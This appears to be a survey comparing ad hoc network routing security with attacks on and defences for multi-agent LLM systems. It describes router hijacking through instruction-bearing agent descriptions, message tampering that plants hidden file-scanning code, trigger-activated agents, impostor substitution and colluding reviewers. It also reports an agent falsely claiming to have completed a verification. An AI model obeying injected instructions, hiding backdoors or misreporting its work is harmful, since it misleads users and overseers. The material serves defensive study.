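Accurate clocks and positioning equipment cost money, so some researchers have looked for wormholes in the network's topology. Nodes report which neighbours they can hear and roughly how far away each one seems to be. A computer draws a map from these reports, and a wormhole can appear as a bend in the map that brings two distant regions close together.

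This method misses some wormholes because different physical layouts can produce the same links. Suppose ten nodes are in a straight line, each within range of only the nodes next to it, and a wormhole joins the two ends. Every node then has exactly two neighbours. Ten nodes in a circle with no wormhole would have the same pattern of links, so no analysis of that pattern can distinguish the two cases. Hu and colleagues make the same point with two networks that a topology-based detector cannot tell apart, although only one contains a wormhole. Rough distance estimates may not help if the attacker can adjust the strength of the signal it retransmits.

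An attacker can also make a wormhole harder to notice by tunneling only the traffic between two chosen nodes a short distance apart, because this barely changes the map.

Directional antennas let nodes compare the directions from which a signal arrives. Hu and colleagues consider this approach promising, but the scheme they discuss needs perfectly aligned antennas and misses some attacks, especially those with more than one wormhole.

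### Agents that win tasks with a description

An AI agent can attract tasks by publishing a false description of itself, much as a node attracts traffic by sending a false route reply. In many systems, an LLM called the router reads the descriptions of all available agents and picks one for each task. The router has no proof that a description is true, just as a node in AODV has no proof that a route reply is true. A description can also contain instructions, which the router may follow.

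*Linguistic Firewall* (Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one malicious agent and four honest ones, which specialised in factual research, mathematics, programming and planning. The malicious agent used its description to tell the router to ignore earlier instructions and send it the query. The malicious agent always answered wrongly, so it could not win any task on merit. The router was a small model, the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, running in the AutoGen framework.

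The router chose the malicious agent for 75.3% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and for 67.3% of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. A random choice among the five agents would have selected it 20% of the time.

Alsheich and colleagues compared this with ANTAP, a router that never reads descriptions and chooses agents by their test results.

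1. Before the system uses an agent, the agent answers a set of trusted test questions, 1,000 in the main experiments. It gets +1 for each correct answer and −1 for a wrong answer or any unauthorised use of a tool.
2. An embedding model turns each question into a list of 768 numbers, so that questions with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. A regression finds the weights that best predict each agent's results from these numbers. The weights for all agents form a matrix, W.
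4. When a new question arrives, the router turns it into a list z and calculates s = Wz, which gives one score per agent. The agent with the highest score gets the question.

ANTAP chose the malicious agent for 0.2% of MMLU questions and 0.4% of BIG-Bench Hard questions. EmbedLLM, an earlier router that also uses test results, chose it for 5.8% and 0.9%. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from ignoring the agents' descriptions rather than from the method used to rank the agents.

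In further tests with other configurations, the router that read descriptions chose the malicious agent in only 19% to 35% of cases, so the 75% figure is not a general rate. A stronger model might also ignore such a crude instruction, although many agents on Microsoft's platform followed instructions from strangers despite running on larger models.

A more serious weakness of testing agents in advance is that an agent could do well in the tests and misbehave afterwards, just as a black hole follows the routing protocol until the data arrives. Alsheich and colleagues examined one form of this with agents that misbehaved only when a question contained a trigger phrase. ANTAP chose these agents for at most 2.4% of the questions with the trigger. But half of the test questions had contained the trigger, so the tests had already exposed the bad behaviour.

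Without those questions, ANTAP still chose the malicious agent for no more than 4.6%, largely because that agent answered only about 33% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with about 71% for the best honest agent. A capable agent with an unknown trigger would probably pass the tests, though the study did not include one.

### Forged profiles among knowledge sources

Mu's master's thesis, *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, studies hijacked routing in a system where organisations such as hospitals keep their documents private. A central server receives each question and decides which organisations should search their documents for material that an LLM can use in its answer. The server is not allowed to inspect the documents, so it relies on a profile that each organisation provides.

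The main experiment had 20 sources, and each source's profile was the average of its documents' embeddings. The attacker made a false profile from only 100 passages on the target subject, taken from elsewhere. The server sent each question to the K sources whose profiles were most similar to it, and Mu counted the question as hijacked if at least one of those sources was malicious. A single attacker hijacked 27% of physics questions when K was one, 68% when K was two and 82% when K was three.

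The honest sources in this experiment each specialised in one subject. When each source instead covered several subjects, their average profiles became less distinctive, and the attacker was the first choice for about 80% of physics questions, compared with 31% in the same test with specialists.

Mu also attacked two other kinds of router, with very different results:

| How the server chooses | Malicious sources | Malicious source is first choice | Malicious source is in top three |
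|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to average profile | 1 of 20 | 27% | 82% |
| Trained neural network | 1 of 20 | 2.3% | 21.7% |
| LLM reading descriptions | 3 of 160 | 73% | 97% |

The LLM was a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which Mu tested on 100 questions. The malicious sources described themselves as the most comprehensive database ever created, with verified answers on every topic. Random ranking would have put them first for about 2% of questions. Unlike the malicious description in *Linguistic Firewall*, this one gave the router no instructions, so a boast alone can be enough. A claim to know everything can attract questions on any subject, whereas a false hop count in AODV deceives only the nodes nearer to the attacker.

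Encrypting the profiles made no difference in a test with average profiles, where the malicious source came first for 33.2% of questions either way. The encryption hid the numbers in the profiles but preserved their ranking, which was all the attacker needed. Some privacy systems also hide which source supplied a document, which makes the attacker harder to find.

Asking several sources reduces the harm from missing information. In one test, three malicious sources returned documents on the right subject that didn't contain the answer. When K was one, they hijacked 41 of 300 questions, and the LLM refused to answer 35 of those. When K was three, they hijacked 124 questions, but the LLM answered about three quarters of them correctly with the help of the honest sources.

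Consulting more sources did not reduce the number of false answers when the malicious sources returned false documents. As K rose from one to three, the share of hijacked questions with a false answer fell from 67% to 31%, but the number of hijacked questions rose from 12 to 26 in 100. Users therefore received eight false answers per 100 questions in both cases. The test was small, but it gives no reason to think that consulting a few more sources protects users from deliberate falsehoods.

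Mu then tried to detect the false profiles. Filters that look for unusual profiles mostly failed, because an honest specialist's profile is unusual too. One filter removed the attacker completely when the honest sources held mixed collections, but it stopped working once the attacker added enough general material to its profile.

Checking the documents each source delivered worked better. The server lowered a source's score whenever its documents matched the question less well than those of the other chosen sources. After a warm-up of 50 questions, the malicious source was never the first choice again. But in these tests it delivered documents on the wrong subject. False documents on the right subject would presumably match the questions well, so the source would keep its score.

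### Rushing, wormholes and timing among agents

Neither study tested a rushing attack or a wormhole among agents, so any account of how they would work there is inference. Rushing should work wherever a collective gives a task to the first agent that offers to do it. An attacker could send a ready-made offer before honest agents had finished reading the task. The collective could use the same defense as a radio network, which is to wait for several offers and choose at random among the acceptable ones, though it would lose time and sometimes pick a worse agent. The routers in both studies compared all candidates before choosing, so a fast reply would not have helped an attacker.

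The closest counterpart to a wormhole is probably an agent that secretly passes its work to another. If M had too little ability to pass ANTAP's tests itself, it could forward the questions to a strong agent and return the answers as its own. M would then receive real tasks. It could keep forwarding them and read everything that passed through, or begin to drop or alter them.

A temporal leash would not expose M. It works for radio because a direct signal's travel time is tiny and predictable, so even a short detour is noticeable. An agent's reply time depends on the length of the text, the load on the servers and the tools it uses. In Alsheich and colleagues' tests, the LLM router alone took between about 0.4 and 2.5 seconds to pick an agent, before that agent had done any work. Forwarding a question to another continent and back adds only a fraction of a second, too little to distinguish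 from the ordinary variation.

A platform could instead time the automatic acknowledgements from M's server, which arrive within milliseconds. That would limit how far away the server can be, but the server could acknowledge a question immediately and then forward it.

Limiting distance would also restrict honest agents, which may have good reasons to use a distant helper. The restriction should be on undisclosed helpers. An operator that hosts the whole collective could search its logs for undisclosed messages between agents, but it would not see what M sends to a helper through a connection outside the platform.

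## What does authenticating messages fix, and what does it leave open?

The black hole in AODV succeeds because A cannot check the sequence number or the distance in M's reply. In the early 2000s, researchers designed routing protocols that let nodes check such claims using authentication, in which each message carries a value that only certain nodes could have calculated. Authentication keeps outsiders from taking part and prevents admitted nodes from making some false claims.

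### SEAD's hash chain

In *SEAD*, Hu, Johnson and Perrig (2003) decided against having every node sign its routing announcements, the obvious way to authenticate them. An attacker could exhaust a node's processor with a stream of forged announcements, because the node would have to check each signature. Signatures also use bandwidth and battery power, even when nobody is attacking, and they don't prevent a compromised node from signing a false distance.

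SEAD instead uses a hash function, H, which turns any input into a fixed-length string of bits. Computing H is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than producing a signature, but recovering the input from the output is practically impossible. SEAD protects a version of DSDV, in which nodes regularly announce their distances to other nodes.

Take five nodes in a row again, A to E, so that no distance exceeds four hops. E prepares three rounds of announcements.

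1. E picks a random value, h0, and hashes it again and again: h1 = H(h0), h2 = H(h1), and so on up to h15.
2. E gives h15 to all nodes in a way they can trust, for example with a signature that a recognised authority has certified. E keeps the other values secret for now.
3. E assigns five values to each sequence number, one for each possible distance, starting from the end of the chain.

| Sequence number | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
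|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h10 | h11 | h12 | h13 | h14 |
| 2 | h5 | h6 | h7 | h8 | h9 |
| 3 | h0 | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |

If the chain ends at hn and there are m possible distances, the value for sequence number i and distance j is h(km + j), where k = n/m − i.

In round two, E announces distance 0 with h5. D hashes h5 once and announces distance 1 with h6. C announces distance 2 with h7, and B announces distance 3 with h8. To check B's claim, A hashes h8 seven times and compares the result with h15. If A already confirmed h13 in round one, it can hash h8 only five times and compare the result with h13.

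Now suppose C is hostile and has received h6 from D. To claim that it is E, at distance 0, C would need h5, which it can't get without reversing H. It can't invent a newer sequence number either, because every value for round three also comes before h6 in the chain. But C can claim a distance of 4 by hashing h6 three times. A node can therefore lengthen a distance but not shorten it, and a longer distance attracts less traffic.

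C can also repeat D's announcement unchanged and claim distance 1. To prevent this, which they call same-distance fraud, Hu and colleagues put a small tree of hash values at each step of the chain, with a different value for each node. C then sees D's value for distance 1 but not its own, so it has to move one step along the chain before it can announce anything in its own name. This takes more resources as the network grows, so in a large network each node instead receives a combination of several values. An attacker might collect its own combination from the values its neighbours announce. With 64 values per step, three values per node and three neighbours at the right distance, the attack succeeds about once in 600 attempts. If nodes wait for three such announcements in a row before they change a route, Hu and colleagues calculate that it would succeed once every 6.74 years.

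SEAD also gives up two features of DSDV. A DSDV node waits briefly before it passes on a new route, in case a better one arrives. An attacker could skip the wait and win traffic, much as in a rushing attack, so SEAD nodes don't wait. A DSDV node that loses its link to E raises E's sequence number to announce the failure. In SEAD only E can raise that number, so the node stops accepting routes to E until E issues a new one.

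These guarantees hold against attackers who don't cooperate. An attacker next to E can send its hash value through a private channel to a partner on the other side of the network, who can then claim to be close to E.

### Ariadne, SRP and ARAN

A hash chain can count hops, but a DSR request carries a list of names. Ariadne protects that list with message authentication codes (MACs), short check values calculated with a secret key. In Ariadne's main version, A and E share a key. The relays use TESLA, the forerunner of TIK, and publish each key after using it.

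1. A calculates a MAC of its request with the key it shares with E. This is the starting value, h0.
2. B adds its name to the list and replaces h0 with h1 = H(B, h0). It also adds its own MAC, using a TESLA key that it hasn't yet published.
3. C replaces h1 with h2 = H(C, h1) and adds its MAC. D does the same.
4. E knows the shared key, so it can calculate h0 itself and repeat the hashing with the names on the list. If the result matches, E sends back a reply with a MAC that covers the list and the relays' MACs.
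5. D, C and B add their TESLA keys to the reply as it passes, and A checks everything.

C needs h0 to delete B from the list, but it has received only h1, unless it overheard A's original transmission, before B had added anything.

Ariadne, SRP and ARAN differ mainly in how many keys somebody must distribute before the network can run.

| Protocol | Keys needed in advance | What the relays prove |
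|---|---|---|
| SRP | One secret shared by sender and destination | Nothing |
| Ariadne with TESLA | The same, and a trusted starting value for every node's TESLA keys | Each relay on the list handled the request |
| ARAN | A certificate for every node from a common authority | The last relay signed the message |

SRP needs the least setup, since only the two nodes at the ends of a route must already share a secret. The destination's MAC covers the list of relays as the destination received it, but nothing protects the list before then. Ariadne can also work without TESLA and its synchronised clocks if every pair of nodes shares a secret, which means 1,225 secrets for 50 nodes.

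Levine, Shields, Belding-Royer and others designed ARAN for networks whose members can coordinate a little on security beforehand. A signs the request, and each relay checks the previous relay's signature, removes it and adds its own. Messages carry no hop count, so an attacker has no distance to falsify. But E answers the first request to arrive, so an attacker can still rush its copy ahead of the others. It can also overload the relays with badly signed messages, as Hu and colleagues feared.

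A node may need to contact the certificate authority to check a certificate, but that requires a route, and the node can't trust the route until it has checked the certificates. Revoking a captured node's certificate is even harder, because whoever controls the node has no reason to forward the revocation notice.

### Proofs of security, and attacks on the proven protocols

The designers of these protocols had mostly argued informally for the protocols' security. In 2004, Buttyán and Vajda proposed a mathematical test, which Andel describes in detail in *Can Ad Hoc Routing Protocols be Shown Provably Secure?* The test compares two models of the same network. In the first, A accepts any route that passes the protocol's checks. The second adds an oracle that knows the true topology and removes every route that doesn't exist. The protocol is secure if the two models always return the same routes.

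An attacker can get A to accept a false route under both SRP and Ariadne. In SRP, an attacker in the right position adds invented nodes to the list in the request. E calculates its MAC over the false list, the attacker passes the reply back, and A finds nothing wrong with it. In Ariadne, the attacker changes the list and calculates new check values that E accepts. The honest relays don't authenticate the reply as it returns, so the attacker can alter the list again to get the reply past them and then, before it reaches A, restore the version that E approved.

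In *Provably Secure On-demand Source Routing in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks*, Acs, Buttyan and Vajda (2004) responded with endairA (Ariadne spelled backwards), in which relays sign the reply instead of the request. Each relay checks that its own name is on the list and that the names before and after it belong to its neighbours, then signs the whole message, including the signatures already there. An honest relay will therefore not sign a list that gives it a false neighbour. Acs and colleagues proved endairA secure in their model, which by April 2005 allowed for several attackers and simultaneous route discoveries.

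The proof depends on several assumptions. The model shows the network at one instant, so nodes don't move. It excludes wormholes, on the grounds that packet leashes deal with them, and it excludes Sybil attacks. *Provable security for ad hoc routing protocols* (Ács, Buttyán and Vajda, 2005) also assumes that nodes authenticate every identity, although the attacker may hold the keys to some of them. "Secure" means only that the route exists, so an attacker may be on it and may later drop every packet. Finding where packets are dropped is left to fault location.

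Andel's 2006 attack on endairA assumes that the attackers share keys. Suppose X is within range of both A and E, but its partner Y is out of A's range. X forwards A's request under Y's name. E signs a reply for the route A–Y–E, X signs it with Y's key, and A accepts a route that doesn't exist. If packets then disappear, A will attribute the loss to Y, and X's own record will be unaffected. The same attack works on ARAN, which Acs and colleagues had also proved secure.

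This attack violates the proof's assumption that no node can pose as another, but it doesn't expose a flaw in the reasoning. The assumption was a poor one, because captured nodes can easily exchange keys. Burmester and de Medeiros showed in *On the Security of Route Discovery in MANETs* (2009) that the reasoning was flawed too. In their attack, two hostile nodes with honest nodes between them hide information in ordinary protocol messages, which the honest nodes relay. A can then receive a properly signed route on which the two attackers appear to be neighbours.

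Andel concludes that nobody can prove a routing protocol secure in general, and suggests rating each protocol by the attacks known to work against it. That seems too pessimistic, since the attempt at a proof made the assumptions explicit enough for others to challenge. But checking by hand was evidently unreliable. Buttyán and Ta (2011), in *Formal verification of secure ad-hoc network routing protocols using deductive model-checking*, noted that many protocols designed to be secure still had flaws, and turned to a systematic search for them.

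### Altered messages between agents

Agent collectives often lack even the basic protection that these protocols assumed. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker can achieve by changing the messages that reach a single agent, an attack they call Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker knows the collective's task but not its structure, and can't tamper with the agents themselves. The attacker uses an LLM to read each message meant for the victim, judge how well the previous instructions worked, and send the victim new ones.

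He et al. tested attacks with several goals on small teams of GPT-4o agents. In multiple-choice questions, the goal was to make the team move its answer four letters along the alphabet, so that B became F. In programming tasks from the HumanEval benchmark, the goal was to make the team's code include a hidden function that scans the user's files. A third goal was to make the team refuse to answer. The table shows how often each attack succeeded in the AutoGen framework.

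| Attacker's goal | Chain | Tree | All connected | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted answers to biology questions | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Hidden function in programs | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Refusal to answer biology questions | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |

In a chain, each agent hears only from the one before it, so nobody can contradict the victim. In the other structures, honest agents often noticed an answer that made no sense, but they were much less likely to object to an extra function that left the rest of the program working. In the fully connected team, targeting the last of the three speakers instead of the second raised the success rate for shifted answers from 43.9% to 95.3%.

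The attack also worked on two existing systems for writing software. In MetaGPT, whose agents form a chain, the hidden function got through in at least 75% of cases, whichever agent was the victim. In ChatDev, it got through in 45% to 69% of cases when the victim was the chief technology officer or the programmer, but never when it was the chief executive or the chief product officer. He et al. attribute the attack's failures to ChatDev's rules, which fix the goal and expected output of each phase. A narrow message format may therefore protect a group of agents even without cryptography.

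He et al. tested no defences. Signatures should stop the attack in the form they describe, because the victim would reject any text that the supposed sender hadn't signed. The attacker could still withhold messages. It could also send the victim instructions another way, such as through a web page, and the victim would then sign the results with its own valid key.

### Agents identified by their place in a workflow

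A signature is useful only if the receiver knows whose signature to expect. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) looked for identity checks in 147 annotated records of AI systems working on the GAIA and SWE-Bench Lite benchmarks. In 77 of the records (52.4%), the system identified an agent or tool only by its position in the workflow, so it accepted whatever process answered at that point. The typical case, found in 45 records, was a retry in which the system repeated a failed call without confirming that the same party was answering.

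These were ordinary benchmark runs without an attacker, and nobody observed a silent substitution. The 52.4% is the share of records in which one would have been possible. The weakness appeared in 83.9% of the SWE-Bench records and 44.0% of the GAIA records, but the SWE-Bench system had only one agent, so the unverified party there was presumably a tool rather than another agent. All 147 records had received a perfect security score from the benchmark's own graders, whose criteria evidently did not cover this weakness.

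Bappy and colleagues then simulated the substitution in a workflow of ten agents, replacing up to two of the three that worked in parallel. Other agents accepted and forwarded the impostor's output in 76% to 78% of runs, with little difference between GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. The workflow included a reviewer, a critic and a final validator, but it recovered the correct result in at most 22% of cases.

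Bappy and colleagues conclude that whether such attacks succeed depends on the structure of the workflow, and that a better model would make little difference. The similar results for the three models partly support this, but the formal argument leaves the model out from the start, so it can't show that the model is irrelevant. Checking a credential at every retry would clearly exclude an impostor without a key, but Bappy and colleagues didn't run the workflow with credentials switched on, so how much this would reduce the harm in practice remains unmeasured.

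### Signed agent descriptions

The A2A protocol has offered part of such a check since version 0.3, released in July 2025. In A2A, each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its skills, its address and how clients must log in. The operator may sign the card, but the protocol doesn't require it. Messages rely on the same kinds of encrypted connections and login credentials that ordinary websites use, and these protect a message from one server to the next. The messages aren't signed, so the receiving agent can't prove to a third party what the sender wrote.

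A signed card would prevent somebody from altering an agent's description or copying it with a different address. It would not have helped the routers that chose malicious agents based on their descriptions, because those agents wrote the descriptions themselves and could have signed them. Signatures would not have stopped the attacks on Microsoft's platform either, since the attacker used properly registered accounts. They would mainly have helped afterwards, by making it harder for anyone to deny having sent a message. Signatures also don't limit how many accounts one attacker may register.

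SEAD works because every honest distance is another node's distance plus one, and a hash function can enforce that step. An agent's claim of skill, such as "able to book a good hotel", doesn't follow from any other agent's claim, so a hash function can't check it in the same way.

A hash chain might be more useful for limiting delegation. The originator of a task could attach a value that each agent must hash once before passing the task on, and refuse results whose value had been hashed more than, say, four times. As in SEAD, a hostile agent could pass the value on unchanged but couldn't recover an earlier one. Like any hop limit, though, the chain wouldn't restrain an infected agent that starts a new task.

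### When agents paraphrase

An agent that rewrites a signed message invalidates its signature. If the trip planner, B, drops the word "quiet" from a hotel request signed by the traveller's assistant, A, the signature no longer matches the text that the booking agent, C, receives. B can sign its own version, but that signature doesn't show C what A wanted.

B therefore has to send A's signed request to C along with its own paraphrase, and sign the two together so that nobody can later attach the paraphrase to a different original. C would do the same if it delegated further. The resulting provenance record shows who wrote each message and which message it responded to. On Microsoft's platform, such a record would have connected the questions about the target's medical schedule to the attacker's instruction, if the intermediary had attached it.

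That condition is a serious one. In Ariadne, C can't hide B, because E shares a key with A and knows the hash chain's starting value. In a chain of delegation, C may not know that A exists, so B can leave out A's message and present the request as its own. The endairA approach seems more suitable here. The record would grow on the way back, with each agent signing its result along with the request it had received, and A would refuse any result without a complete record. A knows what it asked for, so it's best able to notice that "quiet" has gone missing. But colluding agents could still sign for one another, as in Andel's attack, and an agent could leave a secret helper out of the record. Neither He et al. nor Bappy et al. tested such a scheme.

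Passing along the original message also has drawbacks. A's message may contain details the booking agent doesn't need, such as a medical reason for wanting a quiet room. B can't remove them without invalidating the signature, unless A signed each part of the message separately. Every agent that reads the original is also exposed to any instructions an attacker put in it. Those instructions would reach the end of the chain word for word, whereas a paraphrase might have lost them.

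Checking signatures cannot show whether a paraphrase is fair to the original, so somebody must also judge each one. The judge will most likely be another LLM, which an attacker can also try to mislead.

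## Can nodes police their neighbours?

Signatures can't expose a relay that drops packets, but its neighbours might detect this because they can hear what it transmits. In 2000, Marti and colleagues used this idea in two additions to DSR. The watchdog detects nodes that fail to forward packets, and the pathrater chooses routes that avoid those nodes. Neither needs keys or prior trust between nodes.

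### The watchdog

Suppose A sends packets to E through B, C and D.

1. A transmits a packet to B and keeps a copy in a buffer.
2. A keeps listening. The DSR header contains the whole route, so A knows that B should now send the packet to C.
3. If A hears B transmit a packet that matches the copy, A deletes the copy. An altered packet doesn't match, so A can also detect tampering, unless each link has its own encryption.
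4. If the copy is still in the buffer after a set time, A adds one to B's failure count.
5. When the count passes a threshold, A treats B as misbehaving.

B watches C in the same way, and C watches D. If B concludes that C is misbehaving, it sends a report to A, which chose the route.

The watchdog requires radios that can receive packets addressed to other nodes, and every link must work in both directions. It also works best with source routing. In AODV, A would not know which node comes after B, so B could address the packet to a node that doesn't exist and A would count it as forwarded.

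### The pathrater

Each node runs its own pathrater, which scores every node it knows about. A newly discovered node starts at 0.5, and a node always gives itself 1.0. Nodes on actively used routes gain 0.01 every 200 milliseconds, up to a maximum of 0.8. A node loses 0.05 when a link to it breaks, but broken links can't take its score below zero. A node that the watchdog flags as suspect gets −100.

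The pathrater averages the scores of the nodes on each route and picks the route with the highest average. If all other nodes are at 0.5, A's five-node route to E scores (1.0 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 0.60, and a route with one relay fewer scores 0.625, so without further information the pathrater picks the shortest route. After six seconds of constant use, the other nodes on the longer route reach 0.8 and the route scores 0.84, so A prefers it to a shorter route it hasn't tried. If one node on the five-node route is a suspect and the others besides A are neutral, the route scores −19.5. If every route A knows includes a suspect, A can broadcast a new route request.

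Marti and colleagues thought that nodes suspected of misbehaving should slowly regain their standing, because the suspicion might come from a temporary fault or a wrong accusation. Their simulations were too short to include this recovery.

### Throughput, overhead and false accusations

The 50 simulated nodes moved at up to 20 metres per second for 200 seconds. Up to 40% of them joined routes normally but dropped all data.

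With 40% of nodes misbehaving and pauses of 60 seconds between movements, the watchdog and pathrater together raised throughput by 17%. Overhead, the ratio of routing to data transmissions, rose from 9% to 17%. When the nodes moved constantly, throughput rose by 27% and overhead rose from 12% to 24%. Most of the extra overhead came from the new route requests. Without them, throughput under constant movement still rose by 16%, with 6% more overhead. The pathrater alone had almost no effect because it could not recognise nodes that dropped packets.

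Even with no misbehaving nodes, the watchdog wrongly flagged nodes an average of 111 times per simulation under constant movement, or about once every two seconds, and 39 times when nodes paused between moves. Yet throughput was about the same as with an idealised watchdog that made no false accusations. Marti and colleagues suggest that many of the flagged nodes had moved out of range or were in areas with many collisions, so avoiding them was sensible anyway. The false accusations also caused more route requests, which gave senders fresher routes.

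False accusations did little harm here because most relays were easy to replace. The accused node lost nothing either, since other nodes still carried its packets. A selfish node would even benefit, because it would no longer have to carry theirs.

### Six blind spots

Three of the watchdog's weaknesses come from radio itself. Another transmission may collide with B's at A, so A cannot tell whether B forwarded the packet. A therefore counts failures over time before it accuses B. If a collision happens at C instead, A hears B forward the packet but C never receives it. B can then save energy by not resending the packet, or can cause such collisions on purpose by transmitting when C is busy. Finally, B can lower its transmission power so that the signal reaches A but not C.

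A fourth weakness is that the watcher may lie. B could tell A that C is dropping packets when C is forwarding them all. Marti and colleagues argue that A would notice, because E's acknowledgements would keep arriving through B. If B dropped the acknowledgements to hide the lie, C would detect this and report B to E. The argument seems sound for a single liar, but the simulations did not test it, because their misbehaving nodes only dropped packets.

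Collusion is harder to deal with. Suppose B and C belong to the same attacker. A hears B forward every packet to C, which drops them all. The only node assigned to watch C is B, which reports nothing, so A continues to trust both. Marti and colleagues suggest that the network may need to forbid routes with two untrusted nodes in a row. Where few nodes are trusted, that would rule out most long routes.

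The last weakness is partial dropping. Suppose the watchdog reports any node that drops more than 10% of packets, and B, C and D each drop 9%. The watchdog reports none of them, but only about 75% of the packets (0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91) reach E. Forcing each relay to forward at least 90% of its traffic may be good enough against selfish nodes, but a malicious node could use its 9% to drop the packets that matter most.

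### Logs instead of overhearing

Agents can't overhear one another's direct messages, so the closest substitute is the platform's log. A complete log has none of radio's blind spots, and the operator can read C's entries directly, so B can no longer protect C by staying silent. A simple check of the log would also have caught the agent on Microsoft's platform that falsely reported completing a verification. If C runs on another company's servers, however, the log ends at B, and B and C can collude again.

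A hostile agent can also pass on a bad version of a task instead of dropping it, and the log will record only that it passed something on. As with paraphrases, another LLM usually has to judge the content. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, warn that less capable models write poor critiques and that an attacker can use a critique to do harm. Their example is the comment "This plan is too safe; be more aggressive", which could lead an agent to remove its own safety limits.

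### Agents that mark one another's work

*MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest agent counterpart to the watchdog and pathrater. It has no central controller, and agents review one another's work before anyone uses it.

1. A neighbour with the relevant abilities scores the output between 0 and 1, three times independently. The median is the initial score.
2. If the median is 0.40 or lower, or the three scores differ widely, two reviewers assess the output, exchange explanations and score it again.
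3. If their average is still 0.40 or lower, the reviewers produce a correction.
4. Scores accumulate over many tasks. An agent that does persistently worse than its peers becomes "watched", and two reviewers then check everything it produces. If it doesn't improve, it becomes "isolated" and receives no more ordinary tasks.
5. An isolated agent still gets occasional test tasks, and can return to normal work if it does them well.

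The last step gives excluded agents a way to return, which Marti and colleagues wanted for nodes but did not simulate. Comparing agents with their peers also lets the same thresholds work for different models.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge with some agents running on weaker models than usual. It answered 83.9% of questions correctly, compared with 80.7% for the best competing system, and used less than half as many tokens (units of text a model processes). In sparse networks of up to 576 agents, it isolated every degraded agent.

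These agents were failing, but none was hostile. An attacker could do good work until an important task arrived. Hostile reviewers would be a greater danger, because two of them colluding in MeshHeal could reject good work and replace it with their own, whereas a false report in Marti and colleagues' scheme can only divert traffic.

A false accusation can also harm the accused agent's work, whereas a wrongly accused radio goes on forwarding packets. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It (2026)* examines how agents accept blame for a fault that doesn't exist and damage correct work while trying to repair it. In its test scenarios, the agent can't access the evidence that would refute the accusation, so the right response is to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence.

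Reviewers do better when they judge independently. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, asked the agents in a failed system to work out which part had caused the failure. Each agent reviewed the events alone, then voted in private. The votes identified the faulty part more accurately than a single LLM that read the whole record, in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of cases.

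When the agents read one another's assessments before voting, they tended to blame the same agent, which was often innocent. Letting them question each other did not fix this and cost much more. The false accusation on Microsoft's forum spread in similar conditions, since every agent could read what the others had written. A reviewing system should therefore collect all judgements before it shows any of them, although these tests included no agents that lied on purpose.

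### When safety is everyone's job

Nodes can police packet forwarding by watching their neighbours, because a packet arrives if every relay forwards it. More complex work can fail as a whole even when each part looks fine. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams*, using teams of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents were cooperative, and each team ran on a single Claude model.

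One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average would be at least $1,445. The agents had to decide how far to put safety ahead of cost.

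Teams chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with two other models.

Review did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a separate reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. They then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for the system's safety didn't work either.

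Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. In another version, the manager wrote down the system's safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on an ordinary team's safety score, in percentage points across the five models. The second task was to build a news recommender that limited misinformation but still attracted many views.

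| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The lead alone made almost no difference on the recommender, so the combination is the better choice. In a third set of tests, on business proposals, an independent ethics lead raised teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 above the level of a single agent.

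Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. An LLM read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether anyone had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. On the sepsis task, these differences accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. On the recommender they accounted for 16%, which was not statistically significant, so something else must explain most of that gap. The analysis can't prove causation, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them.

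The watchdog avoids this problem because each node has a particular neighbour to watch, but no watchdog is responsible for the whole network. Jing and colleagues describe several defences for agents that make one role explicitly responsible for checking the others, as the safety lead is. Such a role is also an obvious target. An attacker who took over Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead could change every file in the project.

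### Detectors that read the whole network

An operator who can read all messages can also look for hostile agents automatically. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that runs after each round of conversation.

1. An embedding model turns each agent's statements, and each message between agents, into lists of numbers.
2. The detector arranges these lists as a graph, with agents as nodes and messages as links.
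3. A neural network, trained on examples of known attacks, combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents that write to it. It then estimates the probability that the agent is compromised.
4. Before the next round, the system cuts the outgoing links of every suspect.

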